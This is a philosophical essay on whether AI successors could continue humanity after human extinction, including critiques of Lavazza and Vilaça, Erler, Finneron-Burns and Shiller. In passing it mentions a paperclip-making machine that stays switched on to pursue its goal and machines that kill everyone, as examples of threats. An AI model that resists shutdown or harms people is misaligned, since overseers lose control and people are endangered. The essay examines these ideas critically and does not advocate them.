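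An objective-list theorist holds that some things, such as knowledge, achievement and friendship, are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. If the machine can store, explain and use a proof, it seems to have knowledge, and if it worked on the proof for ten years, that seems to be an achievement. Friendship is harder to attribute to it, because someone who would feel nothing at your death is arguably not your friend. The machine might still have some of the goods on the list.

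Sidgwick rejected views of this kind. He held that a person's "objective relations" to things such as truth and beauty are not ultimately desirable apart from the consciousness that comes with them. On a compromise view, close to Moore's position, the items on the list count only when the subject is conscious of them, so an unconscious machine would not benefit from its proof.

Future E can therefore contain well-being only if wanting or knowing something can be good for a creature that feels nothing. A recent exchange about artificial successors gives reasons to doubt this.

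### Successors as insurance

In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) propose building artificial successors in case human extinction becomes unavoidable. They think extinction would be a terrible loss and do not want to hasten it, but a ruined climate or an incurable virus might one day make it inevitable. If the danger grew slowly, people would have time to prepare.

Their model is Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother wants a robot to learn her sick daughter's manners and attitudes so well that it can take the girl's place if she dies. Humanoid robots would copy people in the same way, by observing them and storing their memories as stories, images and sounds. There would probably be too few robots to copy everyone, so a machine-learning system would choose whom to copy and which traits to pass on.

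Lavazza and Vilaça regard sentient beings as the primary source of value in the universe, but expect that these robots would probably not be conscious as humans are. They still think the robots would save part of what extinction would destroy. The robots could behave morally, even if their motives were not moral in the usual sense, and could add to knowledge, perhaps better than humans can. They might also restart life from chemicals, or speed up the evolution of simple organisms until creatures like us existed again. Lavazza and Vilaça therefore give the robots an "intermediate" value, more than instrumental but less than the intrinsic value of a sentient being.

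Because sentience matters so much, Lavazza and Vilaça suggest favouring people with the richest inner lives, such as writers, or old people who have been through a great deal. This part of the plan fits badly with robots that feel nothing. Such robots can copy only what these people say and do, so favouring people with rich inner lives would not give the robots inner lives.

In *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, Erler (2024) replied that the effort might be better spent on preventing extinction. He conceded that prevention could fail and that a fallback is therefore worth considering. His main question was how much the world after extinction would be worth.

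He first assumes, in the proposal's favour, that what makes you the same person over time is a chain of memories, beliefs and desires, and that a system can have all of these without feeling anything. You could then survive as an unconscious machine, and people could, paradoxically, survive human extinction. If knowledge or friendship can be good without experience, surviving in that form might even be good for you.

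Erler does not find these assumptions fully persuasive, and he argues that the goods might be worth little even if the assumptions were true. He imagines an offer of many extra years of life that you would spend like a sleepwalker, completely unaware of what you were doing. You might acquire encyclopaedic knowledge, become a superb pianist or finish your novel, but neither you nor anyone else would ever consciously read it. He thinks few people would want to go on living like that.

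He then drops the assumption that the machines are us. He imagines a world of systems like AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go, with counterparts in science, morality and culture. These systems keep advancing their fields, but no conscious being notices. He doubts this world would have much value, and suggests reading the proposal as a case for *conscious* successors. At best, individual people would live on as those successors, in what he calls a "benign" form of extinction.

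Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *That’s Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors*, answered that people can work to prevent extinction and prepare for it at the same time. They did not discuss the sleepwalker. They defended their robots as guardians of human heritage and as makers of new forms of life that could become conscious and so have "value in the full sense". They also proposed hybrids of silicon and lab-grown brain tissue, partly because studying these might help explain consciousness.

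That concedes most of what Erler wanted. If full value requires consciousness, the robots are valuable mainly because they might restart life, as a seed bank is valuable for the plants it could grow. Robots that never restart life would have only the intermediate value, which seems slight. Lavazza and Vilaça's example of moral behaviour is Klara, who gives up an important component in the hope of saving a sick girl, who can suffer and recover. If Klara gave up the part for another robot that felt nothing, she would only be moving a component from one machine to another.

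### What the sleepwalker proves

People may refuse extra years as a sleepwalker for reasons that have nothing to do with experience. The word "sleepwalker" suggests stumbling about in the dark, some may suspect that the sleepwalker would not really be them, and others may find the idea undignified. Someone who thinks the extra years are merely worthless should be *indifferent* between having them and dying on time, so anyone who is horrified by the offer must be reacting to something more than an absence of value.

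The sleepwalker case also shows what people want for themselves, but they can want other things too. A dying mathematician might accept the years of sleepwalking to finish a proof, even if she knew nobody would ever read it. She may be confused, or she may think that a finished proof is valuable in itself. Most of us would decline, but that does not show that she is wrong.

Everyone who could answer such a poll is conscious. A machine that has aims but is not conscious would accept years without experience, because they would be like its other years. Its acceptance would prove no more than our refusal does, since both it and we would be judging by our own standards.

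The AlphaZero world is better evidence because it concerns the value of a world and not the appeal of a life. But Erler asks whether it contains *much* value, and a world without much value could still have a little. We can test this by comparing it with a world of dust, assuming that nobody will ever come across either. If you would press a button to get the machines instead of the dust, you think that unobserved achievement has some value, unless you secretly hope that the machines are conscious. I doubt that many people would press the button if it also gave a child an hour of earache. Moore similarly thought that unseen beauty must always give way to greater goods.

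Small values can add up, however. If one unobserved theorem were worth a billionth of an enjoyable hour, 10^18 theorems would be worth a billion enjoyable hours, or more than a thousand human lifetimes. An automated civilisation spread over a galaxy might prove that many. Anyone who still refuses to trade the earache for it has to say that unobserved achievement is worth nothing, or that no amount of it can outweigh even a modest conscious good. On either view, Future E has little or no value. Erler's cases make that conclusion attractive, but they do not prove that experience is necessary for value.

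### How anyone could tell

Future E could look exactly like Future C, so judging one a triumph and the other nearly worthless would depend on a difference that nobody can see.

Some philosophers base their case for machine consciousness on *computationalism*, the view that thinking consists of computations, whatever material carries them out. On this view, a machine that reproduced all the relevant computations of a conscious brain would also be conscious. Lavazza and Vilaça point out that this argument rests on strong assumptions and that engineers seem a long way from building such a machine. The argument would also settle little about machines organised quite differently from brains.

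We would need a theory of consciousness to judge those machines, and the theories conflict. According to global workspace theory, a state is conscious when its information becomes available throughout a system, so the right software might be enough. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on the physical pattern of cause and effect in the hardware, so one computer could feel something while another running the same program feels nothing. We cannot decide which theory to use by examining a machine more closely.

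In 2017, Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner proposed a behavioural test for machine consciousness, known as ACT. As Lavazza and Vilaça describe it, the examiner asks whether the machine thinks of itself as something other than its physical parts, and whether it prefers certain events to be in the future rather than the past. The examiner also looks at how it handles ideas such as reincarnation and swapping bodies. Commemorating the dead would be another sign of consciousness. Lavazza and Vilaça think that advanced language models could easily pass unless their training prevented it, and that passing would not settle whether the machine felt anything.

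Such a model has read what people write about souls and funerals, so it might pass the test without being conscious. Suppose we start with a 20 per cent credence that a machine is conscious. If 95 per cent of conscious machines would pass, and so would 90 per cent of unconscious ones trained on human writing, a pass raises our credence only to about 21 per cent. If the machine had been trained without any human discussion of consciousness, and only 5 per cent of such unconscious machines would pass, the same result would raise it to about 83 per cent. These percentages are invented, but they show why the machine's training data matters as much as its answers. Failing the test proves little, since a dog or a baby would also fail.

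Lavazza and Vilaça also suggest giving the robots a limited lifespan and watching whether they try to extend it. This test has a similar weakness. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips has a reason to stay switched on, because it can't make any when it is off. A machine's reports about its own feelings are no better as evidence if its makers can train it to claim or deny having them.

Mistakes in either direction could do great harm. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* considers artificial minds that could benefit far more from resources than humans do. Ignoring their interests could be a moral catastrophe, while a naive attempt to respect them could be disastrous for humanity. If the machines turned out to feel nothing, people might have given up the world without benefiting anyone. This uncertainty is one reason to delay any irreversible handover.

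The long-term future could contain experience even if the first powerful machines were not conscious. Unconscious machines might create good conscious lives if that was their aim, as Lavazza and Vilaça hope. Conscious machines might also fill the world with unconscious workers because these were cheaper. A great deal therefore depends on what the machines are trying to do. But a machine trying to create conscious beings would need to know whether it had succeeded, and unless someone had found a reliable test for consciousness by then, it would be no better able to tell than we are.

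## What must continue for humanity to continue

Suppose conscious machines replaced us and lived well. Two people who agreed about everything the machines did and felt might still disagree about whether this was the end of humanity or a new stage in its history, because they would mean different things by "humanity".

"Humanity" can mean the living members of *Homo sapiens*, or what humans can do and have achieved, such as reasoning, music and science. It can also mean a community with a history, which continues while its members come and go, as a nation does.

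### Species, capacities and community

If humanity is all living human beings, it dies out when the last of them dies. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns's *'Humanity'* shows that many philosophers who write about extinction mean something broader. In 2013 Bostrom defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord wrote about humans because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons. He wanted "humanity" to include any new kinds of moral agents we might give rise to.

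Under Bostrom's definition, our successors need no connection with us except coming from Earth. If humans died out and octopuses evolved into engineers fifty million years later, the octopuses would count as humanity. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, points out that a machine that killed everyone would also count, since it would be intelligent and come from Earth. Under Ord's definition, the machine would count only if it responded to moral reasons.

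Torres also quotes the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who use "human" for *Homo sapiens* and for any descendants with at least comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. A being has moral status if its interests matter in their own right. The machines of Future E would count as humanity under Bostrom's definition if they were intelligent, but they probably wouldn't under Greaves and MacAskill's, because many philosophers think only beings with experience have moral status.

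Ord also uses "humanity" to mean a community. He calls it something greater than ourselves, which grew out of people's ability to cooperate, and he writes about "our potential". Finneron-Burns remarks that she is forty, probably has about forty-three years left, and doesn't expect to make any scientific discoveries in that time. Yet "our potential" is supposed to include her, which makes sense only if humanity is a community that outlasts the people who belong to it at any one time.

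### Four ways in which humanity might end

Finneron-Burns tests these definitions on four cases. In the first, Last Man Standing, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can barely keep themselves alive and can't rebuild the population. Humans still exist, but she thinks humanity is over. A total utilitarian would prefer this to extinction if the survivors' lives were good, but she suspects most people would ask what the point was.

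She sees a weakness in the biological definition because nobody can say how many humans make up humanity, just as nobody can say how many grains make a heap. It is more useful to ask, as biologists do, how many individuals a species needs to keep going. Torres cites estimates for humans ranging from 150 to 40,000. By any of these estimates, the couple's line will die out. But a patient with a fatal illness is still alive, and we could likewise say that humanity is still alive in this case, though dying.

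In another case, the Stupid Virus, an infection removes everyone's ability to reason. People are still *Homo sapiens* but can no longer produce art, science or complex language. Finneron-Burns also considers a version in which people depend so heavily on technology that they lose their intelligence, which could happen in Future B. She argues that anyone who values humanity for its achievements should consider this loss no better than extinction.

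In Hell on Earth, every human life is wretched, perhaps because the climate is ruined or a totalitarian government rules the world. In the remaining case, people upload their minds to machines, or conscious artificial intelligence replaces us. Science and culture continue, and the machines may live longer than we do and feel no physical pain. If humanity consisted only of capacities, achievements and flourishing, it would survive this replacement even though no human beings were left.

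Finneron-Burns concludes that humanity consists of human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. On her definition, it ends in all four cases.

This definition matches what many people care about, but it treats too much of what is good about humanity as necessary for humanity to exist. If somebody cured the virus after a century, her definition would imply that humanity had gone extinct and then returned. It would be more natural to say that humanity had recovered from a terrible illness. In Hell on Earth, we would want to say that humanity was suffering, but on her definition humanity would no longer exist.

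Finneron-Burns also mentions the simpler possibility that flourishing makes humanity valuable but is not part of what humanity is. We could then say that humanity survives in Hell on Earth but has lost much of what made its survival worth wanting. This lets us keep her judgment that the outcome is dreadful without calling it extinction.

### Why bodies might matter

Finneron-Burns accepts that anyone who thinks humanity can't continue without human bodies has to explain why those bodies matter, apart from what people do with them. Her own explanation, which draws on Bernard Williams, is that it may matter *to us* that humans rather than robots have reason and culture, because we feel kinship with our own kind. She grants that it makes no difference from the point of view of the universe.

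People's feelings of kinship don't always follow the boundaries of the species, though. A widower might feel closer to an upload of his wife than to a stranger on another continent. If humans' feelings of kinship decided who belonged to humanity, machines would belong once people grew fond enough of them, and slaves would have been outside it for any owner who felt nothing for them. Finneron-Burns could reply that being of the same species counts whether or not anybody feels kinship. But the feeling was supposed to explain why the species matters, so she would need another explanation.

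Her explanation also supports less than she concludes. She writes that it would be no better for intelligent life to continue without humans than for humans to go extinct. But if humans care about human bodies, it follows only that something they care about would be lost. A woman who leaves a thriving school behind is still dead, but the school may be worth having. Similarly, Future C could count as human extinction and still be much better than a dead planet.

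There may be a better reason to want our successors to have bodies. Much of human culture is about eating, sex, dancing, illness and growing old, and a being that had never had a body might understand little of it. The bodies would not have to be biological, and a good enough virtual body might do.

### Generations that know nothing of one another

The philosopher Johann Frick, who defends the value of humanity's survival, describes a case that is almost the reverse of replacement by machines. Human generations follow one another, but none knows that earlier ones existed, and each has to start from scratch. Somebody has to bring up the children, so we can imagine that machines do it and never mention the parents. Frick thinks the species survives in this case but, as *‘Humanity’* quotes him, "a lot of what we mean by ‘humanity’ is lost".

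In Frick's case, each generation could reason, write its own songs and live happily, so it could meet every explicit requirement of Finneron-Burns's definition. But nobody could mourn their grandparents, learn from their mistakes or finish what they had begun. The case is good evidence that people care about humanity as a historical community as well as about human lives and abilities.

It is weaker evidence about what humanity *is*. A man who loses his memory is still human, and so are his children, even if they never learn who he was. Frick's people descend from humans but know none of their history. The machines of Future C have no human ancestors, though they know all of human history. To compare such cases, we need to separate several ways a successor can be connected to us.

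### Four relations to a successor

*Biological descent* connects parents to the children they produce. *Likeness* is similarity in body, mind or way of life, whatever its cause, so visitors from another galaxy could be very like us by coincidence. *Cultural inheritance* is the handing down of languages, skills, stories and institutions. An adopted child receives these from parents who are not her biological ancestors. *Psychological continuity* connects a person to her later self through memories, intentions and character.

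The table shows which of these relations would hold between present-day humans and four kinds of successor. Uploading here means moving a mind from a brain to a computer that carries out the same processes. As Bostrom defined it in 2002, a successful upload keeps the original mind's memories, skills, values and consciousness.

| Successor | Biological descent | Likeness | Cultural inheritance | Psychological continuity |
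|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species that evolves from ours | Yes | Close between neighbouring generations, but may fade over a million years | Usually, though much of the content changes | No, because each generation consists of new people |
| Genetically redesigned people | Yes, unless designers write the whole genome afresh | As much as the designers keep | Yes, if humans bring them up | No for redesigned children, yes for adults who alter themselves gradually |
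| Uploads | No | Close in mind, and in body only if they have virtual ones | Yes | Yes for the people who upload, no for minds created later |
| Machines trained on human writing | No | Partial, mainly in language and concepts | Yes for what people wrote down, though the machines may not care about it | No |

Psychological continuity has never held between generations. People aren't born with their grandparents' memories, yet humanity has continued, so a lack of psychological continuity between humans and machines can't by itself show that machines don't continue humanity. Uploading is unusual because it might preserve every living person while ending the species. If it worked, the people who uploaded would have more reason to regret that there would be no more human children than to fear for themselves.

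Machines trained on human writing have the weakest connection to us of the four. They inherit part of our culture, but much of it is never written down, such as how a tired parent holds a baby. Training on a person's writing also doesn't turn a machine into that person, just as reading a subject's letters doesn't turn a biographer into the subject.

Which relations between us and our successors matter depends on why we want humanity to survive. According to Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, someone who wants to conserve valuable things that already exist will look for successors with minds and bodies like ours, and may not count radically altered descendants as human. Mogensen contrasts this with someone who cares about the quality of the values that govern the future, and who could accept successors quite unlike us, provided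 they became so "for the right reasons".

Uploads with virtual bodies and human psychologies would satisfy the conservative fairly well. Mogensen suggests that many of us would see a future with billions of these uploads as very different in value from human extinction as we usually imagine it, even though no human organisms would exist. Someone who wanted only biological descent to continue would disagree.

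### Mind children

Moravec describes machines as our children, and an earlier book of his is titled *Mind Children*. The description is a claim about descent, though the relation he had in mind can't be biological. The machines would get their knowledge, culture and original design from us.

Adoption shows that somebody can be a person's child without biological descent. But adoptive parents also take a particular child into their home and spend years bringing her up, and parents and child usually come to feel responsible for each other. A machine that has learned from human writing may have had nothing like this. We could still call it a descendant in the sense that French is a descendant of Latin, but that kind of descent wouldn't by itself mean that we owe it an inheritance.

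Even genuine descendants can harm their ancestors. Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, quotes a passage from *Mind Children* about a world in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". Torres also describes a machine that kills everyone to make paperclips, and calls the machine our successor and its crime parricide. A father has little reason to be comforted by having a son if that son is about to murder him. Similarly, even if machines do descend from us, that doesn't show that we should welcome them.

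### Replacement one step at a time

The table treats the four kinds of successor as separate, but one could gradually turn into another. Suppose doctors learn to replace failing brain cells with chips that do the same job. Later they replace other organs too, and eventually parents have these replacements made in their children before birth. In each generation, the living share of the average body is 95 per cent of what it was in the generation before. Parents love their children and teach them the old songs, and nobody dies early.

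After *n* generations, the living share is 0.95^*n* of its starting value. It falls below half after 14 generations and to about 1 per cent after 90, or roughly 2,700 years if a generation lasts thirty. Some later generation has no living cells. Biological descent also fades, as parents go from passing on cells and genes to passing on only designs.

We can't show that the last generation is human by pointing out that each generation differs only slightly from the one before. That argument starts with the first generation, which is human, and assumes that such a slight difference can't turn humans into something else. But if we start with the machines at the end and suppose they are not human, the same assumption implies that the generation before them was not human either, and so on back to us. Since this reasoning would show both that the machines are human and that we are not, it must be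 flawed.

The mistake is to assume that small differences never matter, however many there are. Each of our ancestors was much the same kind of creature as its parents, yet some of our ancestors were fish. Mogensen notes that we may be unsure whether Neanderthals or the much older australopithecines count as human. That doubt gives us no reason to think there is no difference between a human and a fish.

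So slow replacement shows only that the boundary of the human lineage is vague, and the lineage may still matter. Laws often deal with vague boundaries. A voting age is useful even though nobody suddenly becomes mature on their eighteenth birthday, and people who wanted the biological lineage to continue could similarly set a limit on replacement well before the doubtful cases.

The claim that each step is harmless also holds only if living human bodies have no value of their own. If they do have such value, each replacement loses a little of it, and over ninety replacements the losses add up. Nobody notices any one loss, because each generation compares itself with its parents, who were already partly artificial, and never with the people who began the process. The case therefore can't show that living bodies don't matter, since we would have to know that already to tell that the steps are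 harmless.

A different comparison is a better test of whether lineage matters. Imagine that humans freely stop having children and die out in comfort, and that a factory then builds machines exactly like the last generation in the slow case, with the same songs in their memories. The machines are equally like humans in both cases and have the same culture, but the factory case lacks the chain of parents and children. Anyone who thinks the slow case is better for that reason alone values the chain itself. Many people would probably prefer the slow case, but some of them may be thinking of the loneliness of the last humans, which is a separate reason.

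The slow route also gives every generation a chance to refuse. Mogensen suggests that someone concerned with values might count future beings as human if we could ratify the changes that lead from us to them. The idea is attractive, but each generation might approve of the next even though the first would be appalled by the last. The chips might even cause this approval, for example by making people fonder of chips.

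A chance to refuse also doesn't guarantee that anyone will take it. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) mention that artificial intelligence could lead humanity to extinction even though people could have prevented it at every point, "right to the end". They distinguish this from a case in which machines make the earth unsurvivable for humans. Slow replacement is a preventable extinction, because every generation could reject the next round of chips. But no generation has much reason to think that its own round is the one to reject.

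### Kinds of extinction

Torres counts at least six kinds of human extinction and defines three that help to sort these cases. In *terminal extinction*, *Homo sapiens* disappears entirely and forever. *Final extinction* is terminal extinction that leaves no successors. In *normative extinction*, humanity has successors, but they lack something they ought to have. A comment on Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?* adds *phyletic extinction*, in which *Homo sapiens* becomes a new posthuman species. The terms are not entirely settled, since that comment uses "terminal" only for extinction without successors.

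By Torres's definitions, Futures C, D and E all involve terminal extinction but not final extinction, since machines remain. Future E is also a normative extinction for anyone who thinks our successors should have experiences, and Future D is a normative extinction for anyone who thinks they should share some of our values. Two people could therefore agree on all the facts about D but disagree about whether it is a normative extinction, because they have different standards for what successors should be like.

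If our species evolved or redesigned itself into another, it would undergo phyletic extinction. Slow replacement by chips would be similar, although biologists might hesitate to call the result a species. In such cases there may be no last human whose death marks the end. But if only some people changed and the rest later died out, there would be a last member of *Homo sapiens*, even though the changed people descended from humans.

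None of these names fits the virus that destroys reason, the world of universal misery or Frick's forgetful generations, because *Homo sapiens* still exists in all three cases. Finneron-Burns would say that humanity has ended in the first two, but it is less confusing to say that humans have survived but lost something important.

Extinction might also be temporary. By what Torres calls a minimal definition, human extinction has occurred if humans existed at one time and none existed at some later time. If robots of the kind that Lavazza and Vilaça propose rebuilt human beings a thousand years after the last one died, humans would have gone extinct in this sense, but the extinction would not have been terminal, because it didn't last forever. The new humans would be like us and could inherit our culture from the robots, but the chain of parents and children would have a thousand-year gap.

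In *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, Torres (2025) argues that these distinctions matter in practice because two people can agree that we must avoid human extinction and still want opposite things, if one of them welcomes the replacement of *Homo sapiens*. Torres claims that transhumanists, who want to use technology to transcend human biology, and longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, often care only about final and normative extinction.

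A broad definition of humanity is not enough to establish this, because someone can include machine descendants in "humanity" and still be horrified by the death of every human alive. Torres accepts that people who use such a definition might still call killing everyone a horrible catastrophe, though on their definition it would be closer to genocide than to the murder of all humanity. For Bostrom, however, there is better evidence than his definition. Finneron-Burns quotes him as writing that our species could evolve or modify itself until it was no longer *Homo sapiens* without this being "in any sense a catastrophe", and that such a change might be very desirable.

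## The argument for replacing humanity with better-off successors

Bostrom thought it might be very desirable for humans to turn into something else, whereas the philosopher Derek Shiller argues for replacing them. Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) defends the thesis that once people can design artificial creatures that live significantly better lives than humans and use resources more efficiently, they should engineer the extinction of the human race and devote its resources to those creatures. He starts from something most people believe, that it would be wrong to ruin the future for a small benefit to ourselves, rather than from any dislike of human beings.

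### Two assumptions about artificial minds

Shiller assumes that people will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way they choose. Such minds could fall in love, write novels full of self-doubt and enjoy a beautiful theorem, and they would be conscious. He says he can't properly defend the claim about consciousness, but he sketches an argument in a footnote. Engineers already copy the main functions of neurons with growing success, so they could probably build creatures that act as we do. We credit animals with experiences like ours if they behave like us because of similar mental processes, and we would feel considerable pressure to credit such machines with them too. This argument is stronger for a machine modelled on a brain than for one that behaves like a person because it has learned from human writing.

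He also assumes it will be comparatively easy to leave out human vices. Evolution favoured whatever helped our ancestors survive, whether or not it made them happy. As a result, people grow old and sick, want things they can't have, give in to temptations they later regret and treat strangers cruelly. Intelligence doesn't require any of this, so creatures designed from scratch could be wise, loyal, good-humoured and permanently healthy.

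Designers who are free to leave cruelty out may not know how to do so. If Soares is right that the first machine minds will be messy piles of connected parts, nobody will be able to choose their traits one by one. Competition may also reward traits that no designer wanted. Shiller's argument applies only if people can choose their successors' characters, so it does not support replacing humanity with successors whose characters nobody chose.

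### From sparing the future to improving it

Shiller expects many readers to accept what he calls the *Future Nonmaleficence Principle*. Under this principle, we should not improve our own well-being when doing so would lower that of future generations by far more, even if our choice affects who those future people will be.

The last clause deals with the non-identity problem. Suppose a country keeps burning coal because it is cheap. Over a century this changes where people work and whom they marry, so different children are born. The people who suffer from the heat in 2150 would never have existed if the country had given up coal. If their lives are worth living, the coal hasn't made them worse off. Most people still think the country did something wrong.

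According to the *Future Beneficence Principle*, we should also make future generations much better off whenever this would require comparatively little sacrifice from us, even if it affects who they will be. Shiller argues that anyone who accepts the ban on harming future generations should also accept this principle, because it is hard to find a morally important difference between the two.

Shiller finds the distinction between doing harm and merely allowing it highly suspect. Someone might use it to separate harming from failing to help, since pushing a stranger into a lake seems worse than not pulling him out. Shiller thinks the distinction gets some of its appeal from a different one, between intending harm and only foreseeing it, and neither of his principles mentions intentions.

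The difference between harming and failing to help might instead be that harming lowers someone's well-being, while failing to help leaves it unchanged. But different policies bring different people into existence, so we can't lower the well-being of anyone in the far future. A duty not to lower future well-being must therefore be a duty not to choose the future that contains less of it, which is hard to distinguish from a duty to choose the one that contains more. In a footnote, Shiller considers measuring gains and losses against the course history is already taking, but he answers that history has no settled course when everything depends on what we decide.

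His remaining argument is that nearly every policy with long-term effects will harm some future people and benefit others. If only the harms counted, we could hardly do anything. This shows that benefits to future people count for something, but not how much. A city may build a hospital even though the extra traffic will kill a few people, because the hospital will save many more. That doesn't mean the city must build every hospital that would do more good than harm.

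A critic can also explain why burning coal is wrong without comparing total wellbeing. Perhaps people have a right to a liveable climate, and a government can violate that right even if the victims would not otherwise have existed. People who live ordinary human lives in 2150 will have no similar complaint that we should have built happy machines instead of letting them be born. If rights explain why we must not wreck the climate, someone can accept that we must not harm future people without concluding that we should replace humanity.

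The word "comparatively" in the Beneficence Principle is also ambiguous. If it means that the sacrifice must be small relative to the gain, then the principle becomes extremely demanding, because almost any sacrifice is small next to a utopia lasting millions of years. If it means that the sacrifice must be small by ordinary standards, then giving up the chance to have grandchildren may be too much for many people.

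### The best child one could have

Savulescu proposed that parents should select, from the children they could have, the one they expect to have the best life. He called this the *Principle of Procreative Beneficence* and had medical choices in mind, such as choosing an embryo without a gene for a painful disease. Shiller extends the principle to artificial offspring. He argues that parents should choose them over biological children if they would have better lives, and he thinks it makes no moral difference that they are made of silicon and aren't born.

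Extending Procreative Beneficence to machines depends on whether a machine is among the children a couple *could have*. Suppose a couple learns that a stranger's embryo has better prospects than any of their own. Few people think this obliges them to use it, though it would be just as much a baby as theirs. The principle seems most plausible as advice on choosing among one's own possible children, and calling machines our progeny doesn't show that they are among those children.

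Along with the principle, Shiller's case relies on all the generations that would follow. He thinks they provide the reason for replacement, since a lasting utopia would keep producing benefits long after the first artificial children had grown up.

### What the thesis asks of people

Shiller explicitly rules out imposing replacement on people against their wishes, and he asks nobody to commit suicide. One generation could have artificial children instead of biological ones, or each generation could be much smaller than the last. If every couple had one child, eight billion people would dwindle to one person in about 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years. He thinks the last humans would not have to be lonely, because they would have each other and their artificial offspring for company.

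He also leaves open how strong the reason for replacement is. He allows that humanity may do nothing wrong by continuing to exist, and that a right to reproductive freedom may permit anyone to have biological children. He claims only that replacing ourselves is "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species".

But individuals, not the species as a whole, decide whether to have children. If people remain free to have them, even a small community that ignores the advice can keep humanity going, and in time it could repopulate whatever land the machines left it. Extinction would therefore require either near-perfect agreement for centuries or the force that Shiller forbids. Free people could more realistically bring about a world in which humans are a small minority.

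Shiller mentions a stronger thesis that he considers about as plausible, that we should eradicate all animal life on earth as well. Most wild animals live short, uncertain lives with a great deal of suffering, and the resources that sustain them could support creatures with excellent lives. Some readers will find this a consistent application of the same concern for well-being, while others will think that a principle with this implication is incomplete.

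### Imperfection, repair and variety

One objection is that our lives may be good partly because they are hard. An athlete who could run any distance without effort would have no reason to be proud of running a marathon. Shiller grants this, but replies that designers could give artificial creatures imperfections too, such as mortality, a tendency to gamble, or so much insecurity that they usually fail in love. It would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had given humans exactly the right amount of misery. Nor do we teach children to handle money badly so that they will enjoy financial stability more later.

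This is a good reply to anyone who thinks human limits are ideal as they are, but it is less convincing about the value of obstacles that nobody planned. If a lonely artificial poet discovered that his designers had made him shy to improve his life, he might feel his life had been rigged. Shiller could answer that designers might also leave obstacles to chance, like the bad weather a farmer faces.

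Another objection is that we could improve humans instead. Shiller thinks starting afresh would probably be easier. Nobody designed our bodies to be easy to repair, and our characters result from such complicated interactions between genes and environment that removing one fault may create a worse one. Even perfected humans would need food, space and property, while artificial creatures might need much less.

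The third objection he considers is that humans add to the variety of the world, as gorillas and giant pandas do. He replies that artificial creatures could vary far more than humans, who all share roughly the same body and kinds of goals. If natural variety is what matters, humans have destroyed a great deal of it, and a well-off artificial population could leave much of the earth to nature. He also questions whether it is fair to create people with worse lives just to make the world more varied.

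These replies treat variety as a quantity that one group can supply in place of another. A museum that sold its only Vermeer and bought fifty very different paintings would have a more varied collection, but its visitors might still miss the Vermeer. A comment on *Alignment and Succession* remarks that any forest on earth could be improved. Few people would conclude from this that we ought to replace every forest.

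Finally, Shiller says that keeping a token number of humans in small communities would fit the spirit of his proposal. He thinks that if preserving a species has value, preserving a few members probably achieves nearly all of it. This is a much bigger concession than it looks, because it drops the thesis's requirement that humans go extinct.

### Three ways out

Shiller admits that his conclusion will make people doubt his premises. He suggests that readers may take the paper as a *reductio*, an argument that discredits its premises by showing that they lead to an unacceptable conclusion. Readers who are certain that humanity should not replace itself can conclude that one of the premises is false, but they still have to identify which one.

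Opponents of the argument can deny that anyone will create artificial minds, or that we could ever know if someone did. Shiller considers both doubts very reasonable, especially the second, but points out that they don't answer the moral question. Someone who relies on them would have to welcome replacement if a good test for consciousness were developed next year.

Opponents of the argument can hold that humans have a value that no successor could replace. Shiller finds it hard to see what that value could be. One candidate is naturalness, since no artificial creature could be the product of undirected natural forces, but he thinks giving naturalness so much importance would be arbitrary. He doesn't discuss whether humanity might be valuable for its own sake because of its history, as a widow's wedding ring is.

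Or they can say that we owe very little to future generations. Philosophers have defended versions of this view in reply to the non-identity problem, but Shiller calls it extreme and says few people hold it.

He could have added a fourth way to reject the argument. A sceptic can accept that conscious machines are possible, that we could recognise them and that we owe the future a great deal, but doubt that we could reliably give the machines good characters and good lives. This position is not extreme, and better theories of consciousness would not remove the doubt.

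### A sum with 100 units

Suppose the world has 100 units of resources. A human life uses 1 unit and yields 10 units of well-being, while a successor's life uses 0.5 and yields 20. The table also includes perfected humans, whose lives each use 1 unit and yield 20.

| How people use the resources | Human lives | Successor lives | Total well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| All for ordinary humans | 100 | 0 | 1,000 |
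| All for perfected humans | 100 | 0 | 2,000 |
| All for successors | 0 | 200 | 4,000 |
| 1 per cent for ordinary humans, the rest for successors | 1 | 198 | 3,970 |

The successors have four times the total wellbeing of ordinary humans because they live twice as well and there are twice as many of them. Perfecting humans without adding more people only doubles the total, so Shiller's point about food and space matters even if medicine succeeds completely.

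Keeping 1 per cent of the resources for humans lowers the total by 30, or less than 1 per cent. At today's population, that share would support about 80 million people, far more than any estimate Torres cites of the number needed for the species to survive. The calculation therefore gives a strong reason for humans to give up nearly everything they have, but only a very slight reason for extinction. Almost any other reason to keep humans would outweigh it, such as the pleasure successors take in human company or the chance that we have misjudged successors' lives.

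This calculation simply adds up well-being, no matter whose it is. Shiller doesn't commit himself to that approach. He leaves open whether we should care about the future because we ought to create as many well-off beings as possible, because those who do exist should live as well as possible, or for some other reason. The reason affects which successors we should prefer. Suppose another kind of successor needs only 0.1 units of resources and has a well-being of 2, so its life is much worse than a human one. The resources would support 1,000 of them, for a total well-being of 2,000, and the calculation would favour replacing humans with creatures who are worse off. Shiller's thesis doesn't imply this, because it requires successors to have significantly better lives, but total well-being alone can't explain that requirement.

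Comparing averages would avoid this result and still favour the better-off successors, since 20 is more than 10. Someone who thinks we benefit only people who exist, or who will exist whatever we do, would see no benefit in replacement. The figures also require a single scale for measuring human and machine lives. We can compare two people's holidays only roughly, and comparing a holiday with whatever a machine enjoys would be much harder.

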